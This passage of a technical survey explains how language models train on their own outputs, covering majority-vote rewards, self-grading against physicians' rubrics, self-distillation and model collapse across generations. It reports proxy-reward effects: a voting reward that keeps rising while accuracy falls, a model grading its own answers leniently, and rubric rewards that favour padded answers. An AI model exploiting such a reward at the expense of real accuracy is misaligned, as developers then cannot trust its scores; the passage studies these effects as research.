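$$S(y)\propto R(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Sharpening has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature, except that it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens. Suppose a model starts its answer with "A" 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. It starts with "B" the other 40% of the time and then continues the same way in 90% of cases, which gives that answer a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding picks "A" and misses the most likely answer. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely one can be extremely hard, so sharpening can produce answers that ordinary decoding misses.

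Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each prompt, kept the most probable one and fine-tuned the model on it. For the small model Phi-3.5-Mini, accuracy rose by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic questions and 2% on grade-school math, relative to greedy decoding before training. These figures are inflated because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. In related tests without training, picking the most probable answer sometimes lowered accuracy. Some models' probabilities poorly predicted correctness, and short answers tend to be more probable, so the method could select answers that skipped the reasoning.

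Majority voting shows most clearly when sharpening helps. The model answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues prove that this training converges on the model's initial majority answer, provided the majority never changes along the way. If p is the majority answer's share and each round runs to its optimum, the next share is

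$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

Suppose a model answers one question correctly 50% of the time and gives two wrong answers 30% and 20% of the time. On a second question, a wrong answer has the 50% share, the right answer has 30% and another wrong answer has 20%. With β = 1, the right answers fare as follows:

| Round | Right answer, first question | Right answer, second question | Average accuracy |
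|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 45% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% | 48% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% | 49% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Average accuracy rises throughout training, even though accuracy on the second question falls to zero. If training on one question doesn't affect the model's answers to the others, final accuracy equals the share of questions on which the starting model's majority answer was correct.

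### The generation-verification gap

A model can do better than its majority answer if it can recognise mistakes that it often makes. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the *generation-verification gap*, which is the accuracy of a model's answers after it filters or reweights them using its own checks, minus their accuracy before. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its check accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The accepted answers are then correct 0.32/(0.32 + 0.18) = 64% of the time, so the gap is 24 points. If the check accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the gap would be zero and training on the accepted answers would not improve the model.

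How much a model gains from filtering its own answers depends heavily on the task. The largest Qwen2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and filtering changed this by less than a point. A model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against. The same model solved 9% of small sudoku puzzles, and filtering raised that to 26%. Smaller Qwen2 models saw almost no improvement on the puzzles because they could neither solve a sudoku nor check one, even though checking is easy in principle.

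The gap shrinks quickly over repeated rounds. In the example, a second pass through the same filter would raise accuracy from 64% to 83%, but only if the check stayed equally good. In practice, each round tends to remove the wrong answers that the model can recognise and leave the ones it can't. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on grade-school math, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models also became less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts, probably because they had rejected some rare right answers.

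They also found a source of error in measuring self-improvement. Two models gained more in the first round than their gap allowed, because fine-tuning had taught them to put the answer in the format the test required.

### Filtering with known answers

Early methods used an outside check on the model's outputs. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning and trains on the solutions that reach the known answer. When the model fails, it is given the answer and writes an explanation that leads to it. In 2023, Avi Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced ReST-EM, which in each round samples many solutions per problem, keeps the correct ones and retrains the original model on them.

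The plain model was not told whether each attempt was right. Adding that one piece of information is enough to reverse the outcome of the second question above, where the right answer would rise from 30% towards 100%. The model still learns nothing from a problem on which every sample fails, and the method can reward bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer, which is common on true-or-false questions.

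### Majority votes as rewards

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on benchmark questions without the answers, using the most common of 64 sampled answers to each question as its label. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, and from 31.1% to 54.9% on average over four benchmarks, although it lost 1.4 points on graduate-level science questions. On one set of mathematics problems, training on these labels did almost as well as training on the true answers.

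A majority vote over a model's own answers shows how those answers are distributed, which a single sample can't, but it adds no outside information about which answer is right. Even so, in one run the trained model's average accuracy finished more than 20 points above the starting model's majority-vote score, which would be the ceiling under the simple theory.

One reason is that training on one question affects the model's answers to others, since the same parameters produce them all. He et al. trained a model on single problems, rewarding it for confidence. They chose six problems where the most confident answer was usually wrong. After this training, the model correctly answered two other problems that it had been getting wrong.

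Better answering habits probably explain another part of the improvement. Before training, a smaller model in Zuo and colleagues' experiments scored 25.9% on the easiest of five levels of mathematics problems and 22.3% on the hardest. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. A model that does almost as badly on easy problems as on hard ones is likely to be rambling or misformatting its answers, and voting can correct that without teaching it any new mathematics.

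Zuo and colleagues offer a third explanation, which is that most rewards can be correct even when the label is wrong. Early in a run on the AIME, the vote gave the right label for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Most wrong answers differed from the wrong label, so they correctly received zero. However, a high share of correct rewards doesn't guarantee that training helps. Suppose 5% of the answers to a question are right, 17% give the same wrong answer, and the rest are scattered among other wrong answers. The vote rewards 78% of the answers correctly, but the only answers with a positive reward are wrong, so training on that question pushes the model towards the mistake.

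More votes don't help with such questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the error that comes from drawing too few samples from the error of a model whose true majority is wrong. Take a question with two possible answers:

| Model's chance of being right | Vote is right with 5 samples | Vote is right with 101 samples |
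|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 2% |

Their method makes smaller updates when the vote is split, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. It can't detect when a large majority agrees on a wrong answer, which they say is generally impossible without outside supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes one form of such supervision, checking answers with tools before relying on the vote, so that the most common answer can lose if it is wrong.

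Models trained only on their own votes eventually lose accuracy in long runs. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 problems. At first, training on votes worked at least as well as training on the true answers. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Among other self-rewards, rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, and rewarding low average uncertainty per token made them repetitive. Training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse, which helps explain why Zuo et al. saw so little of it, since their benchmarks contained at most a few hundred questions.

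### Grading with rubrics

Majority voting doesn't work for most open-ended answers, because no two are the same. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B grade its own answers to 4,000 health conversations from HealthBench. The model checked each answer separately against each of the physicians' criteria for that conversation, 11 on average. These criteria, which the plain model lacked, turned a vague question about quality into a series of narrow checks, and this should widen the generation-verification gap.

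On the 1,000 hardest conversations, which were not in the training set, the model's score from GPT-4.1 rose from 0.147 to 0.500. A model trained with a frozen copy of the starting model as its grader reached 0.446. The self-grading model may have done better because its grading improved slightly as it trained. It still graded leniently. Before training, Qwen3-32B gave its own answers 0.288 on the same test, nearly twice the 0.147 that GPT-4.1 gave them.

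The answers became more complete and made better use of context, but they also became longer, less concise and harder to read. When a model is rewarded for meeting many separate criteria, adding a sentence can earn points and rarely loses any. The training and test criteria came from the same benchmark, so the result mainly shows that a model can teach itself to meet criteria of this kind. Training on synthetic conversations and criteria brought smaller gains, which suggests that the physicians' knowledge mattered.

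### A copy that has seen the solution

In 2026, several groups used a model as its own teacher by giving one copy extra information. In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the student answers a problem as usual, and a copy of the starting model, with the reference solution in its prompt, grades every token of the answer. SDFT instead gives the teacher a demonstration of the task, and SDPO gives it feedback, such as an error message from a failed program.

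Let x be the problem, c the solution and R the model before training. The reward for an answer y is the difference between the model's log-probabilities with and without the solution. If the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, Bayes' rule would give

$$\ln\frac{R(y\mid x,c)}{R(y\mid x)}=\ln\frac{R(c\mid x,y)}{R(c\mid x)}$$

The right-hand side measures how much the student's answer raises the probability of the reference solution. A step therefore earns a positive reward if it leads towards the solution and a negative reward if it leads away from it.

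At the optimum, the student writes, without seeing the solution, what the teacher would write after seeing it. This is a good target when the teacher uses the solution to choose a sound method. But a teacher that can see the final number may also favour answers that state it without deriving it, and a student can imitate this only by guessing or memorising. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and adds that reference solutions are often unavailable.

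The table shows average mathematics scores for four models trained with OPSD and with other methods. The last two models were given harder tests.

| Model | Before | OPSD | Fine-tuning on own correct answers | Reinforcement learning | MoEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 13.6 | 14.2 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 32.5 | 33.3 | 34.3 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.1 | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 59.3 |
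| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.6 | 44.5 | 50.7 | 53.3 | 59.8 |

OPSD improved every model, but by less than filtering with a verifier did, and this ranking held in both science and programming. This is surprising, since a full solution contains far more information than a verdict of right or wrong. It is possibly because OPSD uses no outcome reward, so its objective does not measure whether the student's answer is correct. Chen and colleagues may also have tuned OPSD less carefully because it competes with their own method, MoEvolve.

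### Teachers made from unused computation

MoEvolve builds a stronger teacher by using parts of the model that are normally inactive. All four models in the table are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Chen and colleagues made a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B that used all 128 experts in each layer instead of 8.

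The copy got worse at first because the experts had not been trained to work together in such numbers. Distilling from the original model reversed this decline, and reinforcement learning with a verifier then improved the copy. The original model then learned from the copy by reward extrapolation (ExOPD), while still using 8 experts. Its score in the table rose to 59.8, compared with 53.3 for reinforcement learning on the original alone.

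The extra experts added computation but no information about the correct answers. After the repair, the enlarged copy averaged 37.6 in mathematics, the same as the original. The improvement came in the next stage, when the verifier added information about which solutions were right. That stage raised scores by 3.2 to 22.1 points across the four models. Having more active experts helped the model learn more from the verifier's signal. Chen and colleagues report that a teacher trained without the extra experts was weaker and that its student gained less from it.

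In *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026), Zhang makes a teacher from a different kind of model. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking passes each token through the same stack of layers four times, and its next-token probabilities can be read after every pass. If P₁ and P₄ are the probabilities after the first and last passes, the teacher is

$$T(x)\propto\frac{P_4(x)^{1.5}}{P_1(x)^{0.5}}$$

This is the reward extrapolation formula with λ = 1.5 and the first pass as the reference model. Using this teacher assumes that whatever changed with more computation should change further in the same direction.

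Zhang adds a small reward for matching this teacher to ordinary reinforcement learning. The model averaged 64.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 62.3% for reinforcement learning alone, 61.8% for OPSD and 61.2% before training. These are single runs, and the 3.3-point lead over reinforcement learning on the 2024 AIME amounts to one problem in 30. Earlier work used the same extrapolation during decoding, without training, and raised Ouro's score on that test from 50.8% to 59.2%. Training may have captured only part of what the extrapolation offers, though the set-ups differ.

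The method also replaces the teacher with one built from the current model whenever the student nearly matches it. In a simplified case without extrapolation, Zhang shows that m replacements have the same effect as dividing the penalty weight β by m + 1. In the earlier example of a teacher that solves a problem 1% of the time, nine replacements at β = 1 would raise the best student's success rate from 2.7% to 99.6%.

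### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

These results are relevant to a dispute about reinforcement learning with true answers. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported that trained models beat their starting models on a single attempt but lost to them when both had many attempts. This suggested that training had only made the models more reliable at what they could already do. A month later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that longer training on more varied tasks enabled a model to solve problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

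The sharpening view is mathematically correct about the optimum for any one problem. Zhang proves that rewarding correctness, with a KL penalty towards a teacher, raises the total probability of right answers but leaves their relative proportions unchanged. The optimal student redistributes probability among answers the teacher could already have written.

However, a language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so almost any text counts as something it "could already have written". If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, it has about a 1% chance of solving it within 1,024. A later success would therefore usually count as a new ability if the model was first tested with 1,024 attempts, but as an old one if it was tested with a million. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, so it could have played any of its later winning games by chance from the start, but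 few people would say it already had its skill at Go.

The 2026 experiments support the sharpening explanation when the reward comes from the model itself. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using its own confidence as the reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong, at least once from right to wrong. These results don't settle what training against known correct answers can do, since a verifier can reinforce a rare right answer that the model itself would reject.

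The large gains from MoEvolve also don't show whether the model learned to solve new problems, because Chen and colleagues report only the success rate of single attempts. That rate could rise from 38% to 60% just because the model more reliably solves problems it could already sometimes solve.

The transfer between problems suggests how reinforcement learning could add abilities even though it can reinforce only answers that the model samples. Reinforcing right answers to easier problems changes parameters that the model also uses on harder ones. This can lead the model to sample a right answer to a harder problem, which a verifier can then reward. To test this directly, researchers would need to find problems that the starting model fails in a very large number of attempts and check whether the trained model solves them reliably. A reward based on the model's own votes can start the same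 process, but it reinforces a wrong answer whenever the most common answer is wrong.

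## Training successive generations on model outputs

Self-training can also span generations of models, with each new model trained on text the previous one wrote. Developers may do this on purpose, or by accident because the web pages they collect for pre-training now include AI-written text. The degradation that can build up over the generations is called *model collapse*.

### How rare cases disappear

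Suppose each model writes 1,000 sentences, and its successor learns to write each kind of sentence exactly as often as it appears in that sample. A kind with a probability of 0.1% appears once on average but has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, the successor never writes it, so no later model can learn it. If it does appear, it may by chance appear three times rather than once, and the successor then writes it at that new frequency.

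| Original probability | Lost after one generation | Lost after ten | Lost eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 18% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 98% | 99.99% |

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) proves the rule behind the last column. Eventually only one kind of sentence remains, and a case with original probability q disappears with probability 1 − q. The researchers call the loss of rare cases *early* collapse. In *late* collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. Real models also add errors because their capacity is limited and their training is imperfect.

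Total collapse can take a very long time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the expected number of generations before it happens grows in proportion to the sample size. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. But rare cases disappear much sooner, as the table shows, and anything that appears only once in the data can vanish in the first generation.

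### The Gaussian case

The same process is easy to calculate for a bell curve. Each generation draws n numbers from the previous curve, then fits a new curve to their mean and variance. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. It comes out slightly too small, because the sample's mean lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does:

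$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma^2_{t+1}\right]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2_t$$

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while in a few it grows enough to keep the average constant.

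| Estimate of the variance | Expected after 100 generations | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 37% | 13% |
| Unbiased | 100% | 36% |

The mean also drifts, taking a random step with variance σ²/n in each generation. With the unbiased estimate and 100 samples, the expected squared drift grows by 1% of the original variance every generation, without limit. With maximum likelihood, the steps get shorter as the variance shrinks, and the expected squared drift never exceeds the original variance. Maximum likelihood keeps the curve closer to where it started, but loses variety faster.

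Larger samples slow both effects. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) prove in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that the sample has to grow in every generation to prevent collapse, and faster than linearly if the estimate is unbiased. In the Gaussian case, the drift depends on the sum of 1/n over the generations, where n is the sample size. Sample sizes of 100, 200, 300 and so on give a sum that grows without limit, but sizes of 100, 400, 900 and so on keep it below 0.017.

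### Collapse in language and image models

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a set of Wikipedia articles, had it generate the next 64 tokens after every 64-token block of the articles, and fine-tuned the next model on those continuations. They repeated this for nine generations and measured perplexity on real articles, where lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained without any original data, it rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, it rose only slightly.

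Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, but the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, which is expected if rare cases disappear. They also produced some text that the original would almost never have written. Perfectly copying a finite sample can't cause this, so the models must have added errors of their own.

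The team generated the text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation. Beam search removes unlikely text even when the sample is large. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the narrowing came from finite samples alone.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) separated these causes for images in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. They trained each generator from scratch on its predecessor's output. With ordinary sampling, faint cross-hatching on generated faces became stronger every generation, and handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth. When they sampled closer to the most typical images, as developers often do to improve quality, the digits stayed readable but variety disappeared faster, until the generator produced little more than one version of each digit.

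Adding the same real photographs to every generation's training data slowed the decline in quality and variety, and adding enough new ones each time prevented it.

### Replacing data and accumulating data

In most of these experiments, each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but on the web, old pages remain when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared accumulating data with replacing it.

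Their mathematical example is linear regression with d input variables and label noise of variance σ². Every generation adds m examples, labelled by the latest model with fresh noise. If the new examples replace the old ones, the expected squared error after k generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{m-d-1}\times k$$

If the examples accumulate, it is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{m-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{m-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

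The i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. These terms add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64. The table uses σ² = 1, d = 10 and m = 111. The middle row is for replacing all the data each time but generating as many examples as accumulation would have provided.

| Training data | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 | Limit |
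|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.0 | infinite |
| Replaced by a growing set | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.52 | infinite |
| Accumulated | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Accumulating data keeps the error bounded even though the real data shrink to a negligible share of the total. But the synthetic data don't help, since a model trained only on the original 111 examples would have kept its error at 0.10.

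The team also trained small language models from scratch on short children's stories. The table shows their loss on held-out stories (lower is better).

| Model and sampling temperature | First generation | Fourth, accumulated | Fourth, replaced | Tenth, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9 million parameters), 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2 (9 million parameters), 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
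| Llama 2 (126 million parameters), 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

When synthetic stories replaced the originals, sampling at a low temperature made the damage far worse, which supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the *Nature* result. With accumulation, the loss fell below the first generation's, although the synthetic stories added no new information about children's stories. Longer training probably explains this, because the fourth generation trained on four times as much text. In a test with a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, but training the first model for three passes over the original stories lowered it to 1.99.

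Image generators did less well with accumulation. Their error still rose, though slowly, and details such as glasses became rarer in the generated faces. A model can therefore lose rare features even when its average error stays bounded.

### Why some synthetic data can still set a floor

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reply in *Strong Model Collapse* that mixing real and synthetic data isn't enough. They also study linear regression, but with a synthetic source that follows a slightly wrong rule. Let c² be the average squared difference between its rule and the true one, and s the share of the n training examples that are synthetic. When n is much larger than d, the error is about

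$$E\approx\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+s^2c^2$$

The first term approaches zero as the amount of data grows, but the second doesn't. A model fitted to the mixture learns a weighted average of the two rules, which lies a fraction s of the way from the true rule to the wrong one. This adds s²c² to its squared error, however many examples it is trained on.

The paper's warning that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse should be read with this formula. If c² and σ² are 1 and d is 10, a 1% share sets an error floor of 0.0001, and the ordinary error falls to that level only after 100,000 examples. A 10% share sets a floor of 0.01, which the ordinary error reaches after 1,000. Giving the synthetic data less weight lowers the floor, but the best weight approaches zero as n grows.

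When the team trained GPT-2 models on simple stories, a moderate share of synthetic text made the models improve more slowly as the amount of data grew. The researchers expect the improvement to plateau eventually, but they didn't observe this in these runs. When all the training text was synthetic, larger models did better than smaller ones with little data but worse beyond about 30 billion tokens.

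This result is compatible with the one on accumulation because the two groups define collapse differently. In the accumulation example, the total data grow without limit, but the error rises from 0.10 to 0.16 and never falls. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count this as avoiding collapse because the error stays bounded, while Dohmatob and colleagues would count it as collapse because more data no longer reduces the error.

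### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Three concern average error, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all or grow without limit. Four concern the model's output: variety shrinks towards zero, whole groups of cases vanish or blur together, rare cases disappear, or the model produces things that never occur in real data. The eighth, developed in *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), is a change in the *scaling law*, the relationship between the amount of training data and the error.

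These differences have led researchers to interpret the same graph in opposite ways. When Alemohammad and colleagues added synthetic faces to a fixed set of real ones, the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They regarded this as collapse because the distance had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues regarded it as evidence against collapse because the increase had stopped.

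A single paper can also use more than one definition of collapse. The *Nature* paper's Gaussian theorem proves that the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit, but Schaeffer and colleagues show that the drifting mean causes this, not the shrinking variance. Whether the paper's language model results count as collapse also depends on the definition. In an earlier version of that experiment, perplexity rose and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, so the error didn't grow without limit, but the models produced text unlike any real data.

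The definition of model collapse remains unsettled. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as performance that degrades over successive generations. The paper also states that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, but the strong-collapse theorem supports this claim only under a different definition.

Schaeffer and colleagues predict that average error won't rise catastrophically in models pre-trained on the web, because real data accumulate and developers keep improving their filters. They do expect models to lose some rare cases, which could particularly harm minority groups. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tests a related concern, whether repeated training on model-written biographies strengthens social biases. Schaeffer and colleagues' forecast is reasonable for web pre-training, though two of them also worked on the accumulation paper.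 It applies less to post-training, where a developer can replace an entire dataset with a new model's output.

### Why a verifier changes the outcome

A verifier can keep errors from building up across generations because it adds information about which outputs are right. Suppose each model is right 95% as often as its training data. Starting from perfect data and without filtering, accuracy falls to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, after ten generations. If a verifier filters each model's outputs before the next model trains on them, keeping every right answer and only 20% of the wrong ones, accuracy settles at about 94%. Discarding outputs at random would still leave accuracy at about 60% after ten generations.

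In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) calculate how good the check has to be. They consider a simple classifier with two possible labels and unlimited synthetic data. If the check keeps a share a of the correctly labelled examples and a share b of the wrongly labelled ones, training succeeds as long as the generator's error rate is below

$$e^{*}=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If right labels outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data, the new model averages out the errors and reaches perfect accuracy, but if wrong labels outnumber right ones, it learns the opposite of the truth. Without a check, this switch happens when 50% of the generated labels are wrong. A check that keeps 80% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones raises the limit to 73%. The switch is this sharp only with unlimited data and errors that the new model can average out, and many systematic errors in real models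 don't average out.

The team also trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a task whose answers software can check. Its first choice was accurate to within 1% for 20.2% of matrices. When it generated 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the model couldn't reliably identify it, and the candidate it ranked highest was that accurate for only 19.2%.

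A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers from an older model did worse than the older model. When a perfect check filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the older one once e* reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a check that keeps every good answer and just over half of the bad ones. The formula predicts a threshold of about 0.80 for a generator that is wrong 80% of the time, so it predicts the trend better than the exact threshold.

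A stronger model isn't always a better checker. The same researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 to summarise news articles, then selected some of its summaries for training another copy. Llama 3 wrote better summaries, but using it to select them worked about as well as selecting at random. Selecting the summaries to which Llama 2 assigned the highest probability worked better and produced a model that beat the original. The second copy trained on articles that the first had not learned from, so this doesn't show that a model can improve without new information.

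Those experiments cover only one round. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested filters over ten generations in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters on 50,000 passages and had each generation write the training passages for the next. They compared keeping all the passages, a random 70%, and the best 70%. A larger Llama model chose the best passages by testing whether a reader could answer questions about them, summarise them accurately and find them consistent.

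The main measure was how closely similarity in sentence structure followed similarity in meaning. Without a filter, it rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the first passages were artificially regular, it went from 0.52 to 0.54 and then to 0.33, so the removal of irregular text doesn't fully explain the early rise. Only the quality filter sustained the measure. This suggests that it mattered which texts the filter kept, not merely that the dataset was smaller. The measure doesn't test whether the text is true.

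Every generation in that experiment started from the same base model, so the decline passed from one generation to the next only through the text. *SIGMA* (2026) describes comparing this set-up with one that keeps updating the same model. The comparison can show whether repeated updates cause additional damage.

Even a perfect verifier can't restore rare cases that a model no longer produces, such as an unusual proof, because it can only choose among the outputs it receives. A verifier that favours typical answers will speed up the loss, as sampling near the most typical images did. New real data can supply the missing cases. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) proposes another remedy, which steers an image generator away from a copy trained on synthetic images, much as reward extrapolation moves a student away from a reference model. It reports that this fully prevents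 degradation when real images remain in the training set. But *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) found a version of the method unstable over five generations.

### One round of distillation

Some of these results, such as variance falling to zero and output narrowing to a single case, take many generations to appear, so they poorly describe a student that learns once from a stronger teacher. A Gaussian fitted to 100 samples loses only 1% of its expected variance in one round, and an error that compounds over generations has no time to become large.

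Even the loss in one round depends on how the student learns. In the regression example, a student trained on 111 noisy labels from the first model has an error of 0.20, twice its teacher's. With 11,100 labels, its error is 0.101. If it learns from the teacher's exact predictions, it adds no error. Distilling from full token probabilities has a similar advantage, because the teacher's probabilities include rare tokens even when no sample contains them.

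Other results apply from the first round of training. A finite set of teacher answers can omit rare cases, and sampling at a low temperature omits more of them. The error floor in *Strong Model Collapse* appears with only one flawed data source, and a verifier also helps in that case.

However, even when a teacher's outputs set an error floor above zero, they can help a student that has little real data. In the regression with ten variables, a student with 100 real examples has an error of about 0.11, and adding 900 examples from a teacher with a c² of 0.05 reduces it to about 0.05. But a student with 100,000 real examples has an error of 0.0001, and adding 900,000 examples from the same teacher raises it to 0.04.

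The results on repeated training are relevant when students become teachers, as in the MiMo developers' proposed cycle, where each distilled student is the starting point for new teachers. This cycle differs from the chains that collapsed because reinforcement learning between rounds can add information from a verifier. That can correct errors in each generation, but skills that no verifier or new data covers could still weaken from one generation to the next.
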